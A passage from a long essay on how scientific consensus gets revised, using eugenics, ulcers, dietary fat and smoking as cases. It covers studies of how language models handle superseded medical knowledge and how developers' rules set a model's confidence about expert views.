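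| Feeblemindedness is a simple inherited trait (1917) | Weak: family trees based partly on gossip | Weak: most of the evidence was of one kind | Weak: the people it described had no voice | Weak: many geneticists kept their doubts private | High: immigration, class and public spending |
| Homosexuality is always a disorder (1960) | Weak: Hooker's blind comparison had gone against it | Weak: mostly psychoanalysts' own patients | Weak: gay psychiatrists could not speak openly | Weak: most psychiatrists ignored contrary studies | High: religion, law and sexual morality |
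| Smoking causes lung cancer (1964) | Strong: studies that tracked smokers could have refuted it | Strong: different study designs and trends over time agreed | Mixed: mostly doctors and statisticians, in several countries | Strong: Cornfield's team answered objections one by one | High: but the richest interest opposed the conclusion |

Smoking differs most from the other cases in the first two columns. The columns on diversity and dissent show the same difference, but less clearly. The last column is a poor guide unless one also considers which conclusion the interested parties favored. Tobacco companies had strong reason and plenty of money to look for a flaw in the evidence, so their failure to find one made the conclusion more secure. The officials and reformers who supported eugenics, by contrast, already wanted its conclusions to be true.

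For fat and homosexuality, the signs apply only to the factual part of the claim, not to the recommendation or value judgement that came with it.

### Could anyone have read the signs at the time?

These scores may be biased by hindsight, since warning signs are easier to find once the outcome is known. The table also has five claims that later lost much or all of their support but only one that lasted, and one is too few to show that the signs can predict anything.

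Still, people who looked could see most of the weaknesses. By 1930 geologists knew there was no independent evidence for the land bridges. Heron had attacked the eugenicists' family trees in print in 1913. Anyone could have noticed that Bieber had studied only patients, and government auditors described the dispute over dietary fat while it was going on. Ulcers are the hardest case, because a doctor in 1980 could see gaps in the acid theory but had little reason to suspect bacteria. The signs were a reason to be less confident in the old view, but they didn't show what would replace it.

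They would also have raised false alarms. In early 1954 the case against smoking rested largely on studies that asked patients about their past, and most doctors did not yet believe it. Someone today who distrusted every agreement with politics or money behind it would reject human-caused climate change and the safety of vaccines. The case for human-caused warming also has to rest on many independent lines of evidence, because no one can run an experiment on a second Earth.

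Hidden dissent is the hardest sign for an outsider to detect, because it looks like agreement. Eugenics and the psychiatric diagnosis both seemed more widely accepted than they were because some doubters kept quiet.

Anonymous surveys could expose some of this. Vickers and colleagues have suggested asking scientists what they believe and what they think most of their colleagues believe. If many geneticists in 1920 had privately doubted the eugenicists' claims while assuming everyone else accepted them, such a survey would have shown it.

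## How do language models treat knowledge that has been revised?

A language model learns superseded claims along with current ones, because few old documents carry a warning that experts have since rejected their content. Developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, which may include a 1980 textbook, the 1994 recommendation on ulcers and thousands of web pages that repeat one or the other. A doctor who trained in 1980 and read the 1994 recommendation could tell which advice was newer, but the model learns from both at once.

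Most of the text about a recently revised claim may also predate the revision. Fahrbach's point about the growth of science applies here too. If the number of papers doubles every 20 years and a constant share of them discusses the claim, 71% of those papers will predate the revision 10 years after it, 50% after 20 years and 25% after 40. Among papers that state either view, the share stating the old one could be even higher, because authors tend to stop stating a claim once it is settled. On the web, that share could be much lower for views abandoned before the 1990s, since hardly anyone has defended them there. A model is therefore more likely to repeat outdated medical advice from 2010 than outdated geology from 1930.

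### Do models prefer the old answer?

Cochrane updates many of its reviews of medical evidence, so they are useful for testing how language models treat revised knowledge. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the reviews from 2000 to the start of 2024 and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, or a third. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better studies before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help, but that the benefit may be small.

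The team put the 512 questions to eight models, which had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" from memory. They scored the answers against both the latest verdict and the one it replaced. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to each of the three possible answers.

| Model | Match with the old verdicts | Match with the latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
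| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |

Two of the eight models matched the latest verdicts better than the outdated ones, so Vladika and colleagues go too far in concluding that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. No model did much better on either set of verdicts than random guessing, which would score about 33.

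A tendency to favor one answer could also produce gaps of this size. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, which settles a question rather than reversing an earlier answer. A model that always answered "not enough information" would score about 21 on the old verdicts and 16 on the latest ones, so it would look outdated even if it knew no medicine.

The full set of 16,501 reviews gives better evidence that models know older findings best. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training text ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't explain most of the decline. The team counted review titles in OLMo's public training text and found that those of older reviews generally appear more often. Older findings have had longer to spread, which may be why models know them better, though the counts don't prove it.

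A second study seems to show the opposite. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that an organisation had later updated. Each question named the year of the guideline. The options were the current recommendation, a superseded one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". All 14 models chose the current recommendation more often than the superseded one. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the superseded one 15%.

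The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for current guidance.

The two studies disagree mainly because they count different answers as right. Vladika and colleagues asked what is true and marked old answers wrong, while Guan and colleagues asked what a guideline recommended in a past year, so the old answer was correct. For example, the correct answer to a question about the US government's 1990 limit on total fat is "30% of calories", even though the government has since dropped the limit. A model that always gave current advice would do well in the first study and badly on the historical questions in the second. The studies agree where their findings are comparable. Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy declines gradually for newer guidelines,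 with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training text ends.

Models are especially bad at identifying when advice changed. Guan and colleagues asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only about 4% of cases. In 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern. These results are a reason to be wary of a model's answers about what doctors believed in a particular year or how long a consensus has lasted.

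Search tools helped only somewhat. In a separate comparison, one set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on historical questions from 38% to 52%, and on current ones from 80% to 85%. Another set helped less with historical questions and slightly reduced accuracy on current ones. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other pages, and the researchers think these led to the wrong answer.

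### Does new evidence change the answer?

A model can also fail to use new evidence it is given. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions. For each revision, the models received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and GPT-5 graded their responses.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (best model) | Qwen3-4B (a small model) |
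|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the advice had changed | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| Gave clinically correct advice | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| Included the whole revision | 77.9% | 58.5% |

The models rarely repeated the old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept outdated content. More often, the model left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Outdated content was most common, at 10.7%, when the revision had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% overall but hardly changed how often it included the whole revision.

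GPT-5 had also helped to build the test, so its mistakes could have affected both the questions and the grades. Two clinicians checked 300 responses and were slightly stricter, judging that 52% included the whole revision, compared with GPT-5's 57%. They considered 61 of the 144 incomplete responses clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable, so the best model's score of 78% does not mean that 22% of its advice was wrong.

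Noticing that raw data contradict a familiar belief is harder than reading a revised guideline that spells out what has changed. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an AI agent measurements from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one world, gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent recovered the altered law in four of five trials. In one of those four, it noticed that the orbit itself was slowly rotating and used this to reject Newton's law.

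The agent did worse with drag, the resistance that slows a moving object. Drag in the altered world grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in proportion to speed, and the agent recovered this law in only one of five trials. In another trial, its analysis pointed to a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar proportional law because that was simpler. That choice was defensible because the familiar law also predicted new data within the margin Chauhan had set, though it looks as if the agent put a prior belief ahead of the evidence.

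Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials. Just two of those used the ordinary laws for comparison, which is too few to tell whether familiarity caused the failures. The gravity trials still show that an agent can give up a famous law when the data clearly contradict it.

### Can developers remove a retracted claim?

Retracting a paper does not change the text that a model has already learned from. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make two small models forget scientific claims. One test used 141 claims from 91 papers retracted after 2024. They wrote several questions about each claim, divided the questions into two sets, and trained the models to forget the answers to one set. If the training had removed the claims themselves, the models should have failed questions from both sets.

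One common method lowered OLMo's score on the targeted questions from 88% to 45%, but its score on other questions about the same claims fell only from 85% to 78%. The training had mostly suppressed answers to the targeted questions and left the claims in place. A different method worked better on a Llama model, lowering its score on the untargeted questions from 76% to 13%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

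The high starting scores don't show how often models repeat retracted claims, because Paul and colleagues kept only questions that OLMo could already answer. Forgetting may also be the wrong goal. Someone who asks about a retracted paper needs to know that the journal retracted it, and a model that has forgotten the claim can't warn them.

### When "may" becomes "is"

Words like "may" and "suggests" are often a reader's only sign that experts have not settled a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models keep these words. In one case, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

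In one study, five models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model then judged whether each new version sounded more certain, less certain or about the same. Certainty changed in 38 to 64% of the paraphrases and 44 to 75% of the news versions. Three of the five models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

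The exact percentages are uncertain because people agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds more certain. But the judging model matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than a typical rater did. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though they weren't working under the same instructions.

Errors can build up when a model rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Adding instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty reduced changes in certainty in the news versions from 64% to 42%, averaged across the models. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, which removes the overall bias but doesn't much help someone reading a single sentence, because its certainty may still have changed.

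### Do newer models have the same problems?

The error rates above are not a reliable guide to the newest assistants, because most of them come from models that companies have since replaced. The eight models in *Facts Fade Fast* came out between 2023 and January 2025. The most recent model in any of these medical tests is GPT-5.6 Sol, in the study by Zeng and colleagues, and it did much better than the small models. Many current assistants can also search the web, which most of the tests did not allow.

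More capable models may still have some of these problems. In the news-rewriting test, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 44% with the smallest GPT-5.4 model and 46% with the largest. When the largest GPT-5.4 model changed a sentence's certainty, it lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Researchers would have to repeat these tests on the newest models to know which problems remain.

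### Models trained only on old text

A modern model's training data covers both sides of old disputes and how they were resolved. Researchers have therefore built *vintage language models*, trained only on text from before a chosen date, to see what a model absorbs from one period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that simply asking a modern model to write as if the year were 1914 works badly.

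Researchers asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914 in the same style. A program that estimates when prose was written dated most of its continuations to around the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had 20 examples to imitate. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 produced prose that sounded right for the period but was less coherent.

Extra training on about 200 period passages helped a modern model, but experts asked to pick the genuine passage out of four still chose it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the retrained model's version.

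Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, one of the largest vintage models, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask each model in such a family the same question and see at which cutoff date the answer changes.

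### Keeping later text out

A vintage model is useful only if no later knowledge has leaked into it. Luo and colleagues removed the modern library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses that scans of old books often contain. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI to read the scans, because it can insert present-day facts into old text.

Teaching the model to answer questions also risks introducing modern knowledge, since developers usually train it on answers written by a modern model. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's training answers from documents written before 1913, allowing only words from the source passage and common ones such as "the". A modern model still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.

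Some later text got through anyway. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because the date filter let through a later volume of a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a legislative journal that began in 1789. Talkie has correctly named the US president in 1936.

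To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. On the more lenient of two scoring rules, Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's showed some knowledge of 0.6%. These figures are reassuring, but they partly reflect the models' limited knowledge overall. On the same rule, TypewriterLM's answers showed some knowledge of only 20% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 53% for Talkie.

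In text meant to sound like it comes from an earlier period, anachronistic values are harder to detect than anachronistic facts. For example, a slightly too modern opinion about women is harder to spot than a wrong date. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages were plausible for 1914, even the experts found it hard to say how ethnocentric a writer of that time should sound.

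### What Talkie absorbed about race and sex

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had Talkie complete sentences on twelve moral questions and compared it with GPT-5.5. Talkie's completion described marriages between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Few white Americans of the time would have disagreed, since hardly any Americans approved of such marriages even in 1958.

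The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Besides interracial marriage, the questions covered topics including paid work for married women, contraception, abortion, women in high political office, sex between people of the same sex and the employment of openly gay teachers. The researchers had looked for contested moral questions, so the models would probably differ less on moral questions in general.

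This suggests that a model's moral views depend heavily on the text it learns from. But the two models also differ in size and in how their developers trained them to behave, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text's date from the effects of these other differences. Talkie's developers also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, and Yakura and colleagues point out that comparing it with Talkie would be a better test.

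The researchers collected 26 completions for each question and published one that was clear and, where possible, on the side Talkie usually took. Talkie's answers were split on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children.

The researchers also compared Talkie's answers with the earliest available polls, which date from after its cutoff. Talkie agreed with the majority on five of the eight questions taken from old Gallup surveys. Random guessing would match four on average, so Talkie's answers are a poor substitute for an opinion poll.

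None of these studies reports asking a vintage model about heredity or continental drift. Those answers would be especially interesting because historians know a good deal about what experts thought at the time.

### Whose opinions survive in print?

Historians have long warned that surviving documents do not represent everyone who lived at the time. Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995), which Yakura and colleagues cite, is a well-known statement of the problem. Literate people with access to publishers left far more text than everyone else, and libraries and archives chose what to keep. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, so its picture of 1913 depends heavily on what American publishers printed and Harvard kept. Yakura and colleagues describe a vintage model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as a record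 of what the population believed.

Published work can misrepresent what experts believe, as it did with eugenics. A model trained on what was in print in 1920 would probably learn Davenport's confidence about "feeblemindedness" but miss the doubts that Morgan and other geneticists kept private. Current models also learn from what experts publish, so they miss the doubts that today's experts keep private.

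## How confidently should an AI system state today's consensus?

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide in advance how their models should treat expert opinion, because nobody can review millions of answers one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules. Neither wants its models simply to repeat what experts say, and Anthropic explicitly allows its models to disagree with experts. One way to test different rules is to ask how well they would have worked in the historical cases.

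### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A model should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. It should lay out the main arguments on moral questions without a clear consensus, but state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

Widely accepted claims usually have good evidence behind them, so an AI system can usually judge how confidently to state a claim by how widely it is accepted. Acceptance is a less helpful guide in a case like eugenics in 1920, when the claims were widely accepted in print but poorly supported by evidence.

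OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include honesty and human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still wants models to approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user or developer can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one just because they might like to hear it. This resembles what OpenAI called a "user-level" default in 2025, which people can override only by asking explicitly.

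In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Slavery and genocide are obvious cases too, and a rule to condemn them doesn't help a model with a question like interracial marriage in 1958, when nearly all Americans agreed on a view that most now reject.

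Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own assessment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should present several perspectives.

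Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that doing so could make their opinions more alike. This can conflict with the advice to disagree with experts. They say Claude may still call a claim false, but should prefer answers that help people weigh the evidence themselves.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now warns its models, in a rule that no user or developer can override, that their judgement may be wrong even when they are confident. The rule is about letting people monitor, correct and shut down models, so it doesn't tell a model to accept every expert claim. But if a model can be wrong about whether it needs correcting, it can also be wrong about medicine.

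The published rules describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### The US order on "truth-seeking" models

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. One condition is that the models be "truth-seeking", meaning that they must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

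Few people would object to any of that, but it is hard to decide which information is reliable. A geologist in 1950 and a psychiatrist in 1970 would both have said they were following scientific inquiry. The order also requires models to be ideologically neutral, yet it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Many Americans dispute that description, so the order itself takes a side on a contested question.

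### Three policies

A developer could tell a model to defer to the experts, judge the evidence for itself, or adjust its confidence to the kind of claim and the quality of the agreement.

*Deference* means stating what the relevant experts agree on, about as confidently as they do. It lets a model benefit from things experts know that never reach print, such as which laboratory's results other scientists distrust. Users can check the model's answer against a textbook, and a persistent user will find it hard to argue the model out of a view that doesn't depend on its own reasoning. Deference also keeps AI companies from deciding what counts as true. OpenAI expresses a related concern in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains that the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level.

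*Independent judgement* means weighing the evidence and reporting the conclusion it supports, whatever the experts think. A model can read more papers than any specialist, in more languages and from more fields. A model that had read German as well as English would not have missed the early German studies of smoking and lung cancer. A model also has no career to protect, although the company that trains it has its own interests.

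*Graded confidence* starts from the experts' view but doesn't treat every agreement as equally secure. The model's confidence depends on whether the claim has survived direct tests, whether different kinds of evidence support it, and whether people could safely disagree, much as Vickers and Miller suggest. The model also separates facts from recommendations and value judgements. The main advantage is that someone who can't judge the evidence as a whole can often still notice that it all comes from one kind of study. The risk is that a model will find a reason to doubt almost anything.

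### What would each policy have said?

The answers to the questions below are ones a capable model might plausibly have given if it had access to everything in print at the time of each question. They are not the results of an experiment.

| Question | Deference | Independent judgement | Graded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "feeblemindedness" a simple inherited trait? (1925) | Yes, as textbooks commonly taught | Probably not, because critics had exposed flaws in the family studies | Doubtful: the evidence was poor and people in other fields objected |
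| Do continents move? (1950) | No, if the model followed American geologists | Perhaps, because the fossils and glaciers had no better explanation | An open question: geologists disagreed internationally |
| Is homosexuality a disorder? (1970) | Yes, because the official manual listed it | Not in general, given Hooker's blind comparison | Psychiatrists say so, but their evidence comes from patients and the label involves a value judgement |
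| What causes ulcers? (1985) | Too much acid | Acid plays a part, and bacteria may too | Reducing acid heals ulcers, but what starts them is uncertain |
| Should everyone eat less fat? (1995) | Yes, no more than 30% of calories | Cutting saturated fat may help, but the case against total fat is weak | Official bodies say so, but no trial has shown that a low-fat diet prevents heart disease |

Deferring to experts does worst. It gives wrong answers about eugenics and homosexuality, and only partly right answers about ulcers and dietary fat. On continental drift, the result depends on whom the model counts as an expert. A model that deferred to geologists worldwide would have accurately reported a dispute.

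An AI system that grades its confidence avoids the worst mistakes, mostly by being less sure of the old view. In 1985, such a system would have been right not to tell an ulcer patient to take antibiotics, because the first large trial was still under way. The patient would have received the same acid-reducing drug but understood better what doctors didn't know.

A model could have reached the new view early only through independent judgement, but if it had stated in 1985 that bacteria cause ulcers, it would have been right on thin evidence. The same readiness to accept exciting results would have misled it about N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist.

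The eugenics case also shows why a model should assess claims separately. A model that deferred to eugenicists on genetics could easily have deferred to them on sterilization too.

This comparison is unfair to deference because all five cases are famous for how much the experts later changed their minds. The signs that graded confidence relies on also came partly from studying these cases, so we would expect them to fit. A fair test also has to include claims that lasted.

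### What doubt costs when the experts are right

By 1964, a model would have said plainly that smoking causes lung cancer whether it deferred to the consensus or graded its confidence by the evidence, since the consensus was well supported.

Ten years earlier, in early 1954, the policies would have produced different answers. Most doctors did not yet believe that smoking causes lung cancer, so a model that deferred to them would have reassured smokers. Graded confidence would have produced something like "suspected but not proven", which was reasonable but too weak in hindsight. Doll and Hill's first study might have convinced a good independent judge.

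But Ronald Fisher, one of the best statisticians in history, also examined the evidence closely and independently. He found a real puzzle in the data on inhaling, yet reached the wrong conclusion about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Someone with the ability to see through a mistaken consensus can also use it to build a clever case against a consensus that is correct.

A rough calculation shows how much unnecessary doubt could have cost. Among the British doctors, lung cancer killed 1.66 per 1,000 heavy smokers each year and 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers. Suppose that a million heavy smokers ask a model whether smoking causes cancer, and that a hedged answer leads 1% of them to keep smoking when a plain answer would have persuaded them to quit. That is 10,000 people, so:

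extra deaths from lung cancer = 10,000 × (1.66 − 0.07) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 16 a year

This overstates the early effect, because a smoker's risk falls gradually after quitting. It also leaves out heart disease and everything else smoking causes. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that a modest-sounding answer can still do harm. Tobacco companies understood this, since they only needed smokers to doubt the evidence.

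### The price of hedging

The *Brier score* measures how much hedging reduces accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a claim a 70% probability scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.70² = 0.49 if it is false.

Suppose that 2% of settled claims eventually fail. Nobody has measured this rate, so 2% is only an assumption. If a model states the same probability *p* for every settled claim, its average score is:

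0.98 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.02 × *p*²

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0980 |
| 90% | 0.0260 |
| 98% | 0.0196 |
| 100% | 0.0200 |

If 98 of 100 consensus claims hold up, a model that gives each claim 70% confidence receives about five times the scoring penalty of a model that gives each 98%. The less confident model does better on the 2 claims that fail, but much worse on the other 98.

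The failure rate would have to be much higher, above 16%, for 70% to be the better choice. The average score gets worse with the square of the distance between the stated probability and the true success rate, so 70% and 98% do equally well when the success rate is halfway between them, at 84%.

Committees downgraded or reversed about 9% of the firmest cardiology recommendations, so a model should state such advice fairly confidently. When researchers tested medical practices already in use, between 13% and 40% failed, so 70% confidence could be about right for a practice that doctors adopted without good trials.

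The Brier score gives only a small penalty for certainty. If 98% of a set of claims are true, stating each with 100% confidence instead of 98% worsens the average score by only 0.0004, even though a model that is completely certain has no way to learn that it is wrong. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives an infinite penalty for stating 100% confidence in a claim that turns out to be false.

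### How much does grading help?

Graded confidence beats a single level of confidence only if the model can tell strong agreements from weak ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 settled claims have a 1% chance of failing and the other 100 have a 30% chance. Overall, 39 should fail, or 3.9%. A model that says 96.1% every time has an average Brier score of:

0.961 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0375

A model that sorts the claims perfectly, and says 99% for the strong ones and 70% for the weak ones, has an average of:

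(0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0299

That is an improvement of about 20%. But if the model picks the 100 "weak" claims at random, its average rises to about 0.0450, which worsens it by as much as perfect sorting improves it.

A developer should want evidence that a model can detect weak agreement before telling it to hedge. Some signs are easy to check, such as whether a guideline committee labelled its recommendation as expert opinion. Others, such as specialists' private doubts, are nearly impossible to detect in published text.

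### The same mistake in every answer

A doctor with an outdated idea about ulcers misleads a few thousand patients at most, and some of them will see another doctor who disagrees. But a popular model gives much the same answer to everyone. In 2025, OpenAI was already describing systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people.

Suppose a million people each ask about a claim, and any adviser has a 2% chance of being wrong. If each person asks a different, independent adviser, about 20,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that always gives the same answer, the expected number is also 20,000, but there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that everyone does.

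The average accuracy is the same, but a mistake is harder to find when everyone has heard the same answer. Continental drift survived its rejection in America partly because Swiss and South African geologists had learned to look at different rocks. If they had all consulted one model that followed the American textbooks, there might have been less disagreement. Plain answers to settled questions raise this problem much less than plain answers to contested ones, because there is less useful disagreement to lose.

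### Could models freeze opinion?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from the text those users write. The loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of opinion.

The researchers tested the idea with simulations and examined records of people using GPT models, where they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after new versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, since a new version may also attract different users with different requests. Less varied conversations also don't show that a false belief has become impossible to dislodge.

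How a model reports disagreement affects how strong this loop could be. Suppose that 60% of independent writers favour view A and 40% favour view B, and that half of all new text simply repeats the model. If the model always states the majority view:

share of new text favouring A = (0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 80%

The next model would see 80% support for A, even though nobody has found new evidence. If the earlier model had reported the split accurately, and people had repeated it in the same proportions, the share would have stayed at 60%. The inflated figure is a version of Dellsén's problem with unanimity, because many of the voices are only repeating others.

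This is a good reason for models to report how divided experts are, and to name a dissenting view when serious people in the field hold it. It doesn't justify inventing a second side for a question like whether smoking causes cancer, because if 98% of independent writers already agree, the loop can add at most two percentage points to that agreement.

### Pressure from users

Users often want a particular answer. If a model tells one person it is 98% sure that vaccines are safe and tells a more hostile person it is 70% sure, at least one of those figures is badly calibrated. The models tested in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* held firm when users voiced scepticism, but a long argument may be harder to resist than a sceptical question.

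Sometimes the pressure comes from a false premise in the question. Someone might ask why doctors ignored proof in 1983 that bacteria cause ulcers, but the researchers didn't claim to have proof then. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A model should still change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. One test is whether the reason would justify giving everyone else the same new answer. A large new trial would justify that, but a user's anger or persistence would not.

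A model also doesn't have to refuse to discuss rejected ideas. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere claims from what both sides recognise as a performance, such as a persuasive essay. They also allow Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context, such as when it explains what a tarot card means. A model can therefore give a student Fisher's best case against the smoking studies, or explain what a 1968 psychiatric manual said, without endorsing either.

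### How well can models judge research?

Independent judgement would be more attractive if models were reliable judges. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

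Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so models that are better at other tasks are not necessarily better at this one.

The test is limited as evidence about consensus because it involves judging which research idea is more promising, not whether forty years of results support a conclusion, and because the experts' choices are only opinions. But deciding which conflicting evidence to trust more also takes research judgement, so these results are a reason to be cautious about letting a model overrule a field on its own.

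A model can be useful without settling whether a consensus is correct. It can point out that a recommendation rests on a single trial, or that a neighbouring field disagrees, and leave the reader to follow that up. In 1960, it could have helped psychiatrists by pointing out that nearly all their data on gay men came from patients, even if it took no position on whether homosexuality was a disorder.

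### When an official statement changes

Official statements can depart from the scientific consensus, but a deferential model might treat them as the consensus itself because they are the easiest evidence of it to look up. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its web page on autism that vaccines do not cause it. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page to argue that this claim is not based on evidence, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that vaccines given to infants cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

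No new study had shown a link, and medical organisations such as the American Academy of Pediatrics objected. There is no sign that specialists had changed their minds when officials changed the page.

The CDC's argument also relies on a standard that no safety claim could meet, because no study can exclude every possible effect. In a 2019 study of more than 650,000 Danish children, Anders Hviid and colleagues found that children who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval ran from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The study didn't rule out a tiny increase, but it is strong evidence against a large one. The agency had a narrow point, because researchers have studied that vaccine more thoroughly than some others given in infancy, but gaps in the research on those other vaccines are not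 evidence that they cause harm.

A model that deferred to the CDC would have changed its answer overnight. A model for federal agencies might also have treated the new page as contradictory information that it must acknowledge under the executive order. Anthropic's rule about official bodies works better here because it bases confidence on the evidence.

That rule could also go wrong. A model's medical knowledge may be years out of date, in which case an official body that disagrees with it is probably right. The 1994 panel on ulcers contradicted most older textbooks, but it explained the trials that supported its new advice. When an official position changes, a model should look for the evidence that prompted it and check whether other countries' agencies and the relevant medical societies have followed. In the autism case, both checks would have counted against the change.

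### Moral questions

The reliability of a moral consensus is harder to judge. A model that deferred to American public opinion on interracial marriage would have confidently given opposite answers in 1958 and 2021.

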